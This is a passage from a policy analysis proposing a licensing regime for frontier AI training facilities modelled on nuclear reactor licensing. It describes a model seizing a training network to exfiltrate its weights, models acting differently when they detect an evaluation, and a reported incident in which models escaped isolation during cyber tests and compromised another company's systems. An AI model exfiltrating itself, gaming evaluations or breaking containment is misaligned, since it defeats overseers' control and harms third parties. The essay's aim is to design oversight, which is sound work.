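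*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl et al., 2024) proposed that developers make such an argument when they decide to develop a system as well as when they deploy it. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) went further, arguing that structured safety documentation should be mandatory before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. (In reinforcement learning, a model tries tasks and learns from its scores.) It treated full safety cases as an aspiration and acknowledged that making them as rigorous as those in nuclear power would be difficult. In November, OpenAI said in *Managing frontier AI risk* that it had introduced safety cases, a review before a model moves from research to staff use, and another review before release.

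The September guidelines suggest what an application might contain. 卜's Chinese news article, *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, describes them in detail. The documentation covers how the developer trains the model to behave as intended, isolates it, and monitors it. It must explain, for example, how staff find and repair training tasks that a model could cheat on. The developer must keep tamper-proof records of what its AI agents do, and training pauses automatically if nobody responds to a high-priority alert in time. Someone outside the training team looks for flaws in the argument and writes a dissent. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and any of them can veto the run.

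The dissent is a good idea. Touzet and colleagues cite the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, who argues that people who write safety cases tend to collect evidence that a system is safe and overlook contrary evidence. She thinks they should try to show that it is unsafe. But everyone with a veto under OpenAI's guidelines works for OpenAI. Under a compute license, the regulator would also have a veto, and would need staff who could write their own dissent.

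Much of the evidence would come from capability evaluations, tests of what a model can do. Evaluators might ask a model to break into a practice network and record how far it gets. If it fails even with good tools and many attempts, the developer can argue that it is too weak to be dangerous. That argument stops working as models improve. In *Path to Astra* (September 2026), OpenAI concluded that its Astra model met the company's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. This means that, with the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. The safety case for such a model has to rest on its training, safeguards and containment.

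Developers already write some of this down for governments. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, sets out how the company assesses severe risks under California and EU law. It applies to released models and, for some risks, to models used inside the company. A regulator licensing the example facility would also need an analysis of the months when the model is still in training.

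The operator's security analysis could follow the reactor method most closely. One design-basis event could be an intruder, or the model itself, gaining control of the training network and trying to send out the 2 terabytes of weights. The operator has installed a device that limits outgoing traffic from the training halls to 10 megabits per second. At that speed, sending the weights (1.6 × 10¹³ bits) takes about 18.5 days. Even if a thief compressed them to a quarter of their size, sending them would take more than four days.

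The worst single failure would be that of the limiting device, so the operator would need two in series, preferably from different manufacturers so that one flaw doesn't disable both. With one still working, a daily check of the traffic would catch the transfer before more than 108 gigabytes had left, about a fifth of the compressed file. A regulator could verify every step of this analysis without knowing how the model works.

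The same calculation does not limit what a model could do over the connection. A program that attacks another company's network may be only a few kilobytes long and would get through in a fraction of a second.

### No ceiling on what a model can do

A reactor accident can release no more radioactive material than the core contains, and that amount is known. Engineers also know how much heat the fuel gives off after shutdown, so they can size the cooling pumps to remove it and add a margin. For a reactor with 3,000 megawatts of thermal power, the heat is about 200 megawatts at first and roughly 15 megawatts a day later.

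AI developers have no comparable theory. They can predict fairly well how much a larger training run will reduce a model's average error, but not which new abilities will appear. *Certified Safe* warns that some abilities have emerged in sudden jumps. The applicant therefore can't calculate a worst case for the facility's planned run of about 8 × 10²⁶ FLOP. It could compare the run with earlier models, but the run will soon use more compute than they did. If the largest model the owner has tested used 10²⁶ FLOP, the new run will pass that total on day 12 and continue for another 78 days.

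A related problem is that risk assessment assumes analysts can identify in advance most of the ways a system might fail. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), drawing on a workshop with 22 experts, find in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* that this assumption is a poor fit for general-purpose systems working in open-ended settings. They also argue that a capability score shows whether an ability exists but is a poor measure of how likely anyone is to use it or how much harm would follow.

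Wisakanto and colleagues try to adapt the method anyway in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025). They multiply the probability that a dangerous capability exists, the probability that someone misuses it if it does, and the probability that misuse leads to harm. They put the results into broad bands because the data can't support precise figures. The data may not support even that much precision. If experts put the first probability between 0.1 and 0.9, the second between 0.01 and 0.5, and the third between 0.001 and 0.1, the product lies anywhere from one in a million to 4.5 percent. That range is 45,000 to 1, so a regulator could grant or refuse the license on the same evidence.

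Better data would narrow the range, but it is slow to arrive. Jackson and colleagues point out that the usual databases of software flaws don't record whether AI helped an attacker. As more attackers use AI, it will also become harder to find out how often they would have succeeded without it.

Shared causes of failure would matter as much for AI as for the two diesels. Most current AI risk models treat their inputs as independent, which Jackson and colleagues consider rarely justified. Ten inputs form 45 pairs that could be related. Suppose the example facility used one copy of a model to write code and another to check it for sabotage. A flaw in the model's training could affect both copies, much as bad fuel could stop both diesels, so calling this arrangement defense in depth would be misleading.

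If a safety case depends on ten independent claims and the reviewer is 99 percent sure of each, the reviewer should be only about 90 percent sure of the conclusion. To be 99.99 percent sure of the conclusion, the reviewer would have to be 99.999 percent sure of every claim, and it's hard to think of any claim about a frontier model that deserves that much confidence.

The tests themselves may also mislead. A diesel generator behaves the same way in a test as in an emergency, but a model may recognize an evaluation and behave better than it otherwise would. In its guidelines, OpenAI tells staff to track this. Some Volkswagen cars similarly detected emissions tests and cut their pollution only during them, which investigators discovered by measuring exhaust on the road. An AI regulator could likewise rely more on records of how a model behaved in ordinary use, but few such records exist before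 a model has been used.

### Evidence that comes too late

A license to train requires an analysis before training, but most of the evidence about a model comes afterward. For example, OpenAI first judged only that the Astra model might reach the Critical threshold, then ran more evaluations and confirmed that it did.

Reactor licensing has a milder form of this problem. The NRC can leave some questions open in a construction permit because a reactor under construction contains no fuel. A partly trained model already works, so the owner of the example facility would have to keep revising the analysis during the run. *Certified Safe* recommends estimating a model's capabilities at intermediate checkpoints for this reason.

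Testing can also cause an accident. The Chernobyl accident began during a safety test. OpenAI acknowledges in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* that during internal cybersecurity evaluations, its models got past the controls meant to isolate them and compromised systems at another company, Hugging Face. OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards to measure their full abilities. The analysis for the example facility should therefore treat a dangerous evaluation as a hazardous operation in its own right.

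Some evidence is available before training, though, and Feakins and colleagues think AI developers neglect it. They criticize existing AI safety cases for concentrating on deployment, where the argument is essentially that testers found nothing wrong. Aircraft engineers also test their engines, but they mainly argue that they made safe choices throughout the design. An AI developer could similarly explain before training what it had removed from the data, which kinds of behavior its scoring would reward, and who could stop the run. This would let the regulator reject a careless plan, but it wouldn't show how capable the model will become.

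### Licensing without accident frequencies

In *How AI Can Be Regulated Like Nuclear Energy*, an article for Time, the safety engineer Heidy Khlaaf (2023) argues that waiting for a mature science of AI risk is a mistake. Nuclear regulators examine every component, including the software and the concrete, because small failures can combine into large ones. Khlaaf cites the 2003 blackout in the northeastern United States, to which a small software bug contributed. AI systems also consist of hardware, software and data, and nuclear-grade methods for analyzing these already exist. Khlaaf argues that companies that compare their products to nuclear technology should accept the same scrutiny for the products they sell today.

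Khlaaf does not support a compute license. The article opposes general licensing of AI, arguing that it would cover far too much ordinary software and leave the technology to a privileged few. It also dismisses extinction risk from AI as hypothetical, contrasting it with the dangers of nuclear power, whose science is well studied. The case for hazard analysis does not depend on those views, and the events of 2026 have strengthened it. There is now a recorded accident in which a model broke out of its test environment, and an engineer can trace which controls failed and in what order.

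This approach works best on the conventional parts of a facility, such as the software that isolates a model, the network equipment and the access controls. It works less well on the model itself, since nobody can divide a trained network into components and give each one a failure rate. Feakins and colleagues want AI developers to borrow much more from safety engineering, but they too expect many of its quantitative methods to work poorly on models.

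The early history of nuclear power suggests that licensing can start without estimates of accident frequency. The US already had more than 50 commercial reactors operating when WASH-1400 appeared in 1975. Regulators had licensed them using deterministic analyses with pessimistic assumptions, and a compute license could initially rest on the same kind of analysis.

The precedent is useful, but it makes the early regulators look slightly better than they were. In March 1975, a worker at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama used a candle to look for air leaks and started a cable fire that disabled much of one reactor's emergency cooling. Pessimistic assumptions had not covered this kind of accident. Making such assumptions also requires knowing which changes make an accident worse. An engineer knows that less water and hotter fuel are worse, and physics limits how bad either can get.

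For an AI model, the equivalent would be to assume that it can do anything its connections physically allow. The owner of the example facility could design for that during training by keeping the model off the internet and analyzing every route out of the building. The assumption stops being practical once customers use the model, because a model that might do anything could not pass a safety review.

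## Permission to build and start up when construction takes months

An applicant with a finished safety analysis still has to wait while the regulator reviews it. Three recent reactor construction permits took between 14 and 24 months from the day the NRC accepted the application, and a construction permit doesn't let the owner operate the reactor. Companies have built large AI data centers in less time, so a compute license that copied the reactor sequence would often take longer than building the data center.

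### The two-step route at Kemmerer

The process usually starts before a company applies. The company sends reports on the hardest parts of its design to NRC staff, who explain what evidence they will want. These talks are voluntary, and official review times don't include them. TerraPower held such talks for years before it applied to build its Kemmerer plant in Wyoming, according to the American Nuclear Society's *NRC approves TerraPower construction permit*.

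TerraPower filed the application in March 2024. Staff checked that it was complete enough to review and docketed it (formally accepted it) in May, which started the review schedule. Safety and environmental reviews then ran in parallel. Safety reviewers worked through the preliminary safety analysis report, sent the company questions and wrote up their findings. Environmental reviewers compared the plant's effects with those of the alternatives, as the National Environmental Policy Act requires. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards examined the novel safety features and reported to the commissioners in November 2025, according to the NRC.

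The law also requires a hearing on every reactor construction permit, even if nobody objects. Morgan Lewis' *NRC Introduces Major Overhaul of Mandatory Hearings for Reactor Licensing* (2026) traces this requirement to 1957, when Congress wanted the Atomic Energy Commission, which then both promoted and regulated nuclear power, to work more openly. In recent decades the commissioners held the hearing at the end of the review to check the staff's work, and the public took no part. In 2026 the NRC moved it to about 30 days after docketing the application and turned it into a public meeting near the site. The comment period lasts up to three hours, and each speaker gets up to five minutes.

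The NRC justifies the lighter hearing partly on the grounds that it has no role in promoting nuclear power. That reasoning wouldn't apply under the three main AI bills, which would put the regulator in the Commerce Department.

Anyone with a direct stake in the plant can request a separate, contested hearing. A licensing board grants the request if at least one of their objections, called contentions, is specific and well supported.

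NRC staff issued TerraPower's construction permit for the Kemmerer plant on March 9, 2026, after the commission authorized it. TerraPower still needs an operating license, which requires a second safety review and gives opponents another chance to request a hearing. The NRC must also find that the finished plant matches the application. After loading the fuel, operators raise the power in stages and test the plant at each one.

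Under the two-step route, the regulator decides whether a plant may operate only after the owner has spent most of the money, which makes a refusal hard to sustain. In January 1984, a licensing board denied an operating license to the nearly finished Byron plant in Illinois because it doubted the quality of the construction. After an appeal and more hearings, the plant received its license within about a year.

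### The combined license and its tests before fuel loading

Part 52 moves most disputes to the start of the licensing process. An early site permit approves a location before anyone has chosen a reactor for it, a design certification approves a reactor design that later applicants can cite, and a combined license brings the site and design together.

Since a combined license authorizes the operation of a plant that doesn't exist yet, it comes with a list of checks on the finished plant. The NRC calls them inspections, tests, analyses and acceptance criteria, or ITAAC. Each entry names a feature the plant must have, a way to check it, and the result that counts as a pass. For an emergency pump, the check might be a test run, and the pump would pass if it delivered a minimum flow of water. The licensee carries out the checks and reports the results, and NRC inspectors verify a sample. Vogtle's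 Unit 3 had 398 entries. The licensee may load fuel only after the NRC finds that the plant meets all the acceptance criteria.

At least 180 days before the planned fuel loading date, the NRC offers a last chance to request a hearing. The hearing covers only whether the plant as built meets the acceptance criteria.

A compute license could borrow this list of checks almost unchanged. Before startup, inspectors would only have to check whether the building matches what the regulator approved, which they can do in days. But someone has to write the criteria for passing before construction, which is feasible for doors, circuit breakers and network equipment but not for a model that nobody has trained.

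### Review times and building times

The ADVANCE Act of 2024 set deadlines for certain applications, mainly combined licenses that reuse an approved design at an existing nuclear site. NRC staff must finish their reviews within 18 months of docketing, any hearing must end within 24 months, and the final decision is due within 25. According to the law firm Pillsbury, Executive Order 14300 shortened the limit for a final decision on any new reactor to 18 months.

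The 18 months that the NRC advertises for Kemmerer cover only the staff's technical review. The permit came 22 months after docketing, five months earlier than originally scheduled. In July 2025 the agency set a new target of deciding by the end of that year, and it missed that target by about three months.

TerraPower began non-nuclear construction in June 2024, 21 months before it received its construction permit, according to World Nuclear News' *NRC issues construction permit for first Natrium plant*.

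A contested hearing has its own schedule. In its March 2026 proposal, the NRC expected most to finish within 8 to 14 months, according to Orrick's *NRC Proposes to Streamline Contested Hearings in Licensing Proceedings* (2026). The final rule took effect on December 3 and sets a target date for each of three tracks. *The NRC Put a Clock on Reactor Hearings* (Gayed, 2026) gives the targets as 262 days after the hearing notice for the most complex cases, 217 for most renewals and amendments, and 147 to 162 for the simplest. The complex track includes any new reactor that doesn't use an approved design. The first 127 days on that track are for deciding whether to hold a hearing, and the board then has 135 days to rule on the contentions. Gayed expects most proceedings to take 11 to 13.5 months in total, presumably including appeals to the commissioners.

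The main time saving is that hearings now start once the board admits a contention, instead of after staff finish their technical review. The final rule dropped proposals to split the hearing request into two rounds and to require more evidence at the outset, both of which would have made it harder for opponents to bring a challenge.

The best-known fast data center is xAI's Colossus in Memphis. xAI says the first 100,000 chips took 122 days to get running in 2024, and that it added another 100,000 in 92 days. It saved time by moving into an empty appliance factory. At Abilene, Texas, the developer Crusoe began the first two buildings of a site for OpenAI in June 2024, and the first racks of chips arrived about a year later. xAI bought a warehouse for a second Memphis site in March 2025, and in January 2026 Elon Musk announced that a gigawatt cluster was running there, though outside estimates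 at the time put its power well below a gigawatt.

| Project or rule | What the time covers | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Kairos Hermes, a test reactor in Tennessee | Docketing to construction permit, 2021–2023 | 24 months |
| Kairos Hermes 2, at the same site | Docketing to construction permit, 2023–2024 | 14 months |
| Kemmerer | Docketing to construction permit, 2024–2026 | 22 months |
| ADVANCE Act | Docketing to final decision | 25 months |
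| Executive Order 14300 | Limit for a final decision | 18 months |
| Contested hearing, complex track | Notice to the board's decision | 262 days |
| Colossus, first 100,000 chips | Start to running, 2024 | 122 days |
| Abilene, first two buildings | Groundbreaking to first racks, 2024–2025 | About 12 months |
| Second xAI site in Memphis | Purchase to announced startup, 2025–2026 | About 10 months |

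Waiting two years for a permit adds a third to the schedule of a reactor that takes six years to build, but it makes a six-month data center project five times as long.

Data centers already need permits, mostly from state and local authorities. The Congressional Research Service's *Data Center Energy Infrastructure* (2025) finds no federal requirement that applies to all of them. Federal agencies get involved in some cases, such as when a project needs a new interstate gas pipeline or sits on federal land. The report also notes that a data center usually takes less time to build than the power plant or other electrical infrastructure it needs.

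### How the NRC is trying to speed up

Under current NRC rules, an applicant can request a limited work authorization to start certain early jobs, such as foundations, before getting a permit. The NRC's *Increased Flexibility in the Mandatory Hearing Process* (2026) keeps the rule that this work is "entirely at the risk of the applicant", so if the NRC later refuses the permit, the applicant has paid for work it can't use.

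The July 2026 proposal would go further by narrowing the legal meaning of "construction". Nuclear News' *A closer look at the NRC's reactor licensing revamp* (2026) quotes the proposed definition, which covers only work that can affect a part's ability to perform a safety function. An owner could build much of the rest of the plant without asking the NRC for permission. The proposal would also create a general license for building certain important components once the NRC has docketed an application. A general license is an authorization that a rule grants to anyone who meets its conditions.

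Part 57, a separate proposal from May 2026, is for microreactors and other reactors with similarly low risks. As Beveridge & Diamond's *NRC Proposes New Licensing Framework for Microreactors* describes it, an applicant would submit the final design and complete operating programs together, and the NRC would do one safety review. The agency thinks it could issue an operating license within 6 to 12 months of accepting an application, provided the application is complete, construction stays on time and any hearing is quick. One construction permit could cover many reactors of essentially the same design, each with its own operating license. Questions the NRC had already settled for the design would not be reopened.

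Builders of repeat units could also start some construction under a general license before they had a permit. They would need a docketed application and a factory-built design that the NRC had already licensed, and they couldn't bring nuclear fuel to the site. The NRC considered a general license for a whole reactor and concluded that the Atomic Energy Act doesn't allow one. For AI data centers, Congress would have to write the general license into the law in advance.

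Licensing under Part 57 can be fast because the worst accident at a qualifying reactor is small. To qualify, a reactor must limit the accident dose at the site boundary to 1 rem, about three years of natural background radiation, and hold no more than 10 metric tons of fuel material. A frontier compute facility couldn't pass any equivalent test, since nobody can calculate the worst that its models might do. The case for licensing one quickly has to be that unpowered chips are harmless.

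An October 2026 rule also reduces the amount of review by letting applicants reuse test data from Energy Department and military reactors. Applicants must show how the data meets the NRC's requirements and identify any differences in design, site or hazards that could affect safety, as Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026) reports. This would work well for a data center with identical halls. The owner could submit the first hall's test results for the second, along with a list of everything that had changed.

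The November 2026 rule on the advisory committee limits the committee's reviews to safety-significant issues, including "truly novel or noteworthy" technologies, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026). An AI regulator with its own expert committee could use a similar filter. The committee would not have to review most data center buildings, but nearly every frontier training run would count as novel, because the model may be able to do things no earlier model could.

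### Four approvals for the example facility

Suppose the example facility's owner breaks ground in month 0 and finishes the four halls in months 6, 9, 12 and 15. The 90-day training run that uses all four can then start in month 15. The table shows how four kinds of approval would change those dates. The 60-day site check and the 14-day hold are assumptions.

| Approval | First hall starts | Last hall starts | When the regulator can refuse |
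|---|---|---|---|
| Permit before groundbreaking, at Kemmerer's pace | Month 28 | Month 37 | Before construction |
| Permit before groundbreaking, 18-month limit | Month 24 | Month 33 | Before construction |
| Approved standard design and a 60-day site check | Month 8 | Month 17 | Before construction |
| General license with notification | Month 6 | Month 15 | Only after a violation |
| No building permit, 14-day hold before each hall | Month 6½ | Month 15½ | Before each startup |

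Requiring a permit before groundbreaking is closest to reactor practice but suits data centers worst. After an 18-month wait the owner would probably want newer chips, so the regulator would have approved a facility the owner no longer intended to build. An early permit does catch mistakes that are expensive to fix later, such as halls that share one cable route or a layout with no room for a second set of guarded doors. It catches little else, because at that point there is no network to test. It would also be easy to avoid. An owner could move into an existing building, as xAI did, or build an ordinary cloud data center and fill it with AI chips afterward. To prevent that, the permit would have to apply to installing the chips.

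With a standard design, only the first applicant waits for the full review. A design that specified the chips would soon be out of date, so the approval should cover parts that change slowly, such as the devices that limit outgoing traffic, the power cutoffs, the doors and the activity logs. Any flaw the regulator missed would repeat at every site that used the design. An owner could also cite the approved design but build something slightly different, and only tests on the finished hall would reveal the difference. A regulator also can't assume that companies will seek approval in advance. Part 52 offers a license to manufacture reactors of one design in a factory, but Power Magazine reports that the NRC has yet to issue one under those rules.

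A general license with notification would hardly delay the owner, who could start building after filing the site's location, its planned power and the names of everyone in control. The regulator would know where to send inspectors but would not have approved anything. This suits the construction phase, when there is little to approve. Owners could evade the requirement by not filing, or by registering parts of the site under different companies to keep each below 10 megawatts. If the site used 200 megawatts, the regulator could probably detect the evasion from the electricity supplier's records.

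Hold points delay each decision until there is evidence to inspect. Inspectors can test a finished hall and, before a large run, read the actual training plan. The drawback is that chips sit idle during a hold. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, estimated that building a data center with Nvidia H100s costs about $45,000 per chip, or $11,250 a year over four years. At that price, an idle hall of 25,000 chips loses about $770,000 a day, and a 14-day hold costs about $11 million. Holding all four halls for that long would cost $43 million, around 1 percent of what the facility cost to build. Newer chips cost more, but the percentage would be similar.

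The money already spent also puts pressure on the regulator, as it did at Byron. The first hall will have cost more than $1.1 billion by the time an inspector arrives. A refusal would be less drastic than at a reactor, though, because the owner could use the hall for weather forecasting or sell the chips.

People will also disagree about what counts as "starting" a hall. Engineers have to power up new chips to find the faulty ones, which can take weeks, and an owner who wanted to begin early could call the first training run a test. xAI made a somewhat similar argument at Colossus, where it ran gas turbines before it had an air permit for them, claiming that temporary turbines didn't need one.

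Even if a regulator places a hold on each hall, it still needs a hold on large training runs. At 40 percent utilization, one hall performs 2.5 × 10¹⁹ operations per second and reaches 10²⁶ FLOP in 46 days. Before the last hall opens, the first three will have run for a combined 18 months, long enough to perform about 1.2 × 10²⁷ FLOP. A regulator that waited for the complete facility would miss all of this computation, which is 50 percent more than the large run planned for the finished site.

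### A draft approval

For the example facility, the regulator could combine a general license for construction with hold points for startup, and offer an approved security design to owners who want a shorter review. The owner would file a notice and the safety analysis before groundbreaking, and the regulator would review the analysis during the six months of construction. Six months is the fastest review the NRC hopes to achieve under Part 57, so a new agency might well take longer, and the first hall would then have to wait to start up.

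The central conditions might read as follows.

1. The licensee may build all four halls and install accelerators without further approval. It bears the loss if the regulator later refuses to let a hall start.
2. Until a hall has passed its startup tests, the licensee may power the accelerators only to check that they work. During these checks it must keep the hall disconnected from the other halls and from outside networks, load no model weights, and delete any model that the checks produce.
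3. The licensee must report the results of the startup tests for each hall. The regulator then has 14 days to repeat any test or object. If it does neither, the hall may start.
4. The licensee must give 30 days' notice of any training run above 10²⁶ FLOP. If the run will use more than twice the compute of the largest run that the safety analysis covers, it may not start until the regulator agrees in writing.
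5. Further training of an existing model counts toward the same total as the original run.

The startup tests would follow the pattern of the reactor list. Four of them might be these.

| What the owner promised | Test | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Two devices in series each limit outgoing traffic to 10 megabits per second | Bypass each device in turn and try to send a large file for an hour | No more than 4.5 gigabytes leaves |
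| Staff can cut the hall's power from two separate places | Cut it from each | Every accelerator stops within 60 seconds |
| The hall has no link to halls that haven't passed | Trace the cables and send test signals | No signal gets through |
| The inventory lists every accelerator | Check the serial numbers of 300 accelerators chosen at random | All 300 are on the list |

If 1 percent of the hall's accelerators were missing from the inventory, a sample of 300 would have a 95 percent chance of including at least one of them. The owner could run all four tests while engineers were still looking for faulty chips, so the hold might not delay a well-prepared hall.

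Under the conditions, a hall that has passed its own tests can start even if the regulator has fallen behind, because inspectors can come back the next month and shut it down if they find a problem. A training run that goes far beyond earlier ones has to wait for the regulator, because deleting a dangerous model doesn't help if someone has already copied it.

A contested hearing on the complex track would take 262 days, almost three months longer than building the first hall, so public hearings need to move to a different point in the schedule. Following Part 52, the regulator could hold the full hearing on the standard security design, when no finished building would sit idle until the result. For each site, it could hold a public meeting in month 1 and afterward hear only objections that a hall had failed its tests.

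Owners might accept the holds more readily if the license also came with benefits. The Institute for Progress proposes "Special Compute Zones", where the federal government would speed up permits and help finance power plants for clusters of at least 5 gigawatts, 25 times the size of the example facility. In return, companies would commit to much stronger security, which the think tank argues competition keeps them from paying for on their own. The offer could be valuable, since a new transmission line takes an average of ten years. But an owner that already has enough power could turn it down, so the hold points would have to be mandatory.

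Condition 4 would require the owner to get written consent for the planned 90-day run, because the run needs about 8 × 10²⁶ FLOP and the largest run in the safety analysis used 10²⁶. The regulator could give consent in stages, much as operators raise a new reactor's power step by step. The owner would test a saved copy of the model when the run reached 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, on day 23, and again at 4 × 10²⁶, on day 46. Training could continue during the tests, but the consent would lapse if the results didn't arrive within a week.

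## Why reactor licensing became slow

The draft approval for the example facility assumes a regulator that can review a safety analysis in six months and check a finished hall in 14 days. Reactor licensing began to slow before the NRC existed and before most of the rules that people now blame for the delays. In 1965 the Atomic Energy Commission took about a year to process a construction permit application. By 1970 it took more than 18 months, because its caseload had grown about sevenfold while its regulatory staff had grown by only half.

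Few people dispute that licensing is slow, but the evidence only partly supports critics' claim that licensing is why American reactors cost so much and take so long to build.

### Where the time goes

The NRC wrote its older rules for large water-cooled reactors, so a company with any other design has to meet rules that don't fit it or ask for exemptions. One rule requires a plant to have electric power both from the grid and from its own emergency supply. NuScale designed a small reactor that can cool itself without that power, because its cooling water circulates by natural convection, but the company still had to request an exemption and defend it. Mike Franovich, a senior NRC official, calls regulating by exemption "inherently inefficient" in Nuclear News' *Proposed rules on ALARA, reactor licensing revamp introduced by NRC* (2026). Exemptions let the agency license an unusual design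 without waiting years for a new rule, but they become a problem when the agency keeps granting the same one instead of changing the rule.

Applicants also pay for the review by the hour. *Overcoming the Regulatory Bottleneck via Agent-to-Agent Protocols* (Dave, Grabaskas and colleagues, 2026) reports that the NRC has to recover nearly all of its budget from fees, and that it charges about $318 an hour for its professional staff. The ADVANCE Act of 2024 lowered the rate for advanced reactors. Under hourly billing, the applicant bears the full cost of each extra question. The blogger Vernon describes an alternative from Jack Devanney, founder of the reactor company ThorCon. Devanney would fund regulators with a charge on each megawatt-hour that plants produce, so regulators would earn more when safe plants ran more.

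The fees are small relative to the cost of a large plant. According to Roberts's *Lessons Learned from Part 52 Implementation*, written for the plant's operator, Southern Nuclear, NRC staff spent 143,000 hours inspecting Vogtle 3 and 4 between 2012 and mid-2022. At $318 an hour, that comes to about $45 million on a project that cost roughly $35 billion. Some of the hours were wasteful. In its *10 CFR Part 52 Construction Lessons-Learned Report* (2024), the NRC acknowledges that it assigned resident inspectors according to the company's published schedule, and that the company still paid for their training and meetings when construction fell behind.

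Environmental review became a serious part of licensing in 1971. Opponents of the Calvert Cliffs plant in Maryland had sued the Atomic Energy Commission, which let its hearing boards ignore environmental effects unless someone raised them. A federal appeals court ruled that the commission had to weigh those effects itself at every stage. Licensing nearly stopped for about 18 months while the commission rewrote its procedures. Today the environmental review delays a license only when it takes longer than the safety review.

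In the 1970s and early 1980s the NRC also kept changing its requirements for plants already under construction, particularly after the Browns Ferry fire and Three Mile Island. A year's delay during construction costs the owner far more than a year's delay before it, because the owner pays interest on everything it has spent so far. If an owner spends $5 billion at an even pace and borrows at 8 percent, interest adds about $1.4 billion if construction takes six years and $3.2 billion if it takes twelve.

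Finally, caution has been the safer choice for NRC staff. A reviewer who approves a bad design may have to explain it to Congress, but nobody gets into trouble for asking another round of questions. Vernon thinks engineers and executives in the industry have much the same incentive, because approving something that contributes to an accident can end a career. For decades the agency's mission statement mentioned protecting people and the environment but not the downsides of delay. The ADVANCE Act required the NRC to add to it that licensing should be efficient and should not unnecessarily limit the use of nuclear energy.

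### NuScale's design review

NuScale ran into several of these problems at once. The NRC accepted its design application in March 2017 and finished the safety review in August 2020, about 41 months later. Dave and colleagues report that the NRC made 4,000 formal requests for more information, about three a day, and that NuScale spent more than $500 million and two million hours of labor on the application. Much of that money must have gone into designing the reactor, which the company had to do anyway, so the $500 million overstates the cost of regulation, although people often cite it as that cost.

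NuScale caused part of the delay by changing its design during the review. When it redesigned the valves in the emergency cooling system, NRC staff had to go back over work they had finished. The NRC caused other delays. It had no clear definition of a "credible" event, so the two sides argued over which accidents the plant had to withstand. Separate branches reviewed separate chapters of the application, which works badly for a plant whose safety features depend on each other. The NRC also couldn't add staff quickly, since filling a job took an average of 148 days in 2023.

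The next review went faster. The NRC approved a more powerful version of NuScale's reactor in May 2025, 22 months after accepting the application. Much of the 41 months the first review took therefore looks like a one-time delay because the design was new. Before the second approval, NuScale lost its first customer, a group of utilities in Utah, which canceled in November 2023 after the expected price of the power rose by about half.

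### What the cost studies found

If regulation drove up the cost of American reactors, the same technology should have cost less elsewhere. Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus (2016), in *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors*, tested this with 349 reactors in seven countries, 58 percent of all reactors built. They compared "overnight" costs, which leave out interest, as if each plant were built in one night. Costs rose far more steeply in the United States than in most of the other countries, and in South Korea they fell. They concluded that nuclear power does not inherently become more expensive.

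Regulation is only one possible explanation for the difference. In South Korea, a single utility designs, builds and runs all the reactors. In the United States, costs varied widely under the same regulator. *Historical Construction Costs of Global Nuclear Power Reactors*, a summary from the Breakthrough Institute, where Lovering and Nordhaus worked, cites the St. Lucie 2 reactor in Florida, which its owner finished in six years for about $3,100 per kilowatt. Other American plants at the time took much longer and cost much more.

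Koomey, Hultman and Grubler (2016), in *A reply to "Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors"*, object that leaving out interest hides most of what a delay costs. They also note that South Korea was the only one of the seven countries where costs fell in the modern era, and that its figures came from its nuclear utility and were not independently audited. They dispute that Three Mile Island ruined a healthy industry, because 40 percent of US project cancellations came before the accident. They are right about interest, and the Korean figures are a weak basis for optimism, but their criticism does not explain most of the gap between the United States and the other countries.

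*Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction* (Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues, 2020) divides the cost of American plants of one standard Westinghouse design into 61 categories and tracks each from 1976 to 1987. Indirect costs, such as engineering, supervision and temporary buildings, made up 72 percent of the increase over that period. The paper also models the cost of the containment building up to 2017. Safety checks that interfered with work on site accounted for about 30 percent of the increase in the building's cost, and design changes and a general loss of productivity accounted for the rest. In one survey, workers blamed missing tools and materials for 27 percent of their unproductive time.

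The 30 percent figure is rough and probably understates the effect of safety rules, because the study counts redesign as research and development even where safety was one of the reasons for it. The direct costs of the containment building are only 3 to 4 percent of a plant's total cost.

A newer estimate is in the same range. *Analysis of Stakeholder Involvement in Nuclear Power Plant Cost Overruns* (Forsyth, Larsen and colleagues, 2026) compares two model plants based on 1987 data, a well-run project that took 72 months and a typical one that took 98. It divides responsibility for the difference as follows.

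| Cause | Share of extra cost | Share of extra time |
|---|---|---|
| Design and management | 40.6% | 27.8% |
| Construction subcontractors | 26.1% | 19.1% |
| Regulator | 22.2% | 13.0% |
| Equipment suppliers | 11.2% | 40.1% |

The regulator accounts for about 3.4 of the 26 months of delay. Its share of the cost depends heavily on the model's assumption that the NRC caused all the rework that resulted from starting construction with an unfinished design. A company can also start too early on its own. But both plants in the model had to follow NRC rules, so the comparison leaves out whatever those rules added to the cost of the well-run plant.

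### Vogtle 3 and 4

Vogtle's owners planned to finish Unit 3 five years after pouring the first nuclear concrete. It took more than ten.

| | Plan | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Unit 3 in service | April 2016 | July 2023 |
| Unit 4 in service | April 2017 | April 2024 |
| Total cost | $14 billion | About $35 billion |

The industry blames the NRC for some of the delay. *Part 52 Construction Lessons Learned* (Nichol, 2022), a presentation for the Nuclear Energy Institute, counts an 11-month delay in approving the reactor design and an 8-month delay in issuing the license. It also lists a redesign to withstand an aircraft impact, which the NRC required after it had approved Westinghouse's earlier design. *Vogtle 3 & 4 Challenges Faced & Overcome* (Echols, 2024) attributes at least 10 months of licensing delay to the Fukushima accident.

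The license had to wait for the design approval, so these delays may overlap. Unit 3 entered service about 88 months late, and Nichol's figures account for 11 to 19 of those months, or about an eighth to a fifth. Most of the remaining delay came after construction began.

Staff and consultants at Georgia's Public Service Commission, which regulates electricity prices, gave three main reasons for the delays, according to the Atlanta Journal-Constitution: the project never had a realistic schedule, the companies weren't prepared for nuclear quality standards, and Westinghouse hadn't finished enough of the design before construction started. Westinghouse went bankrupt in 2017. A commission witness quoted by Capitol Beat blamed poor management before and after the bankruptcy. China's first reactor of the same design, at Sanmen, was also about five years late, under a different regulator.

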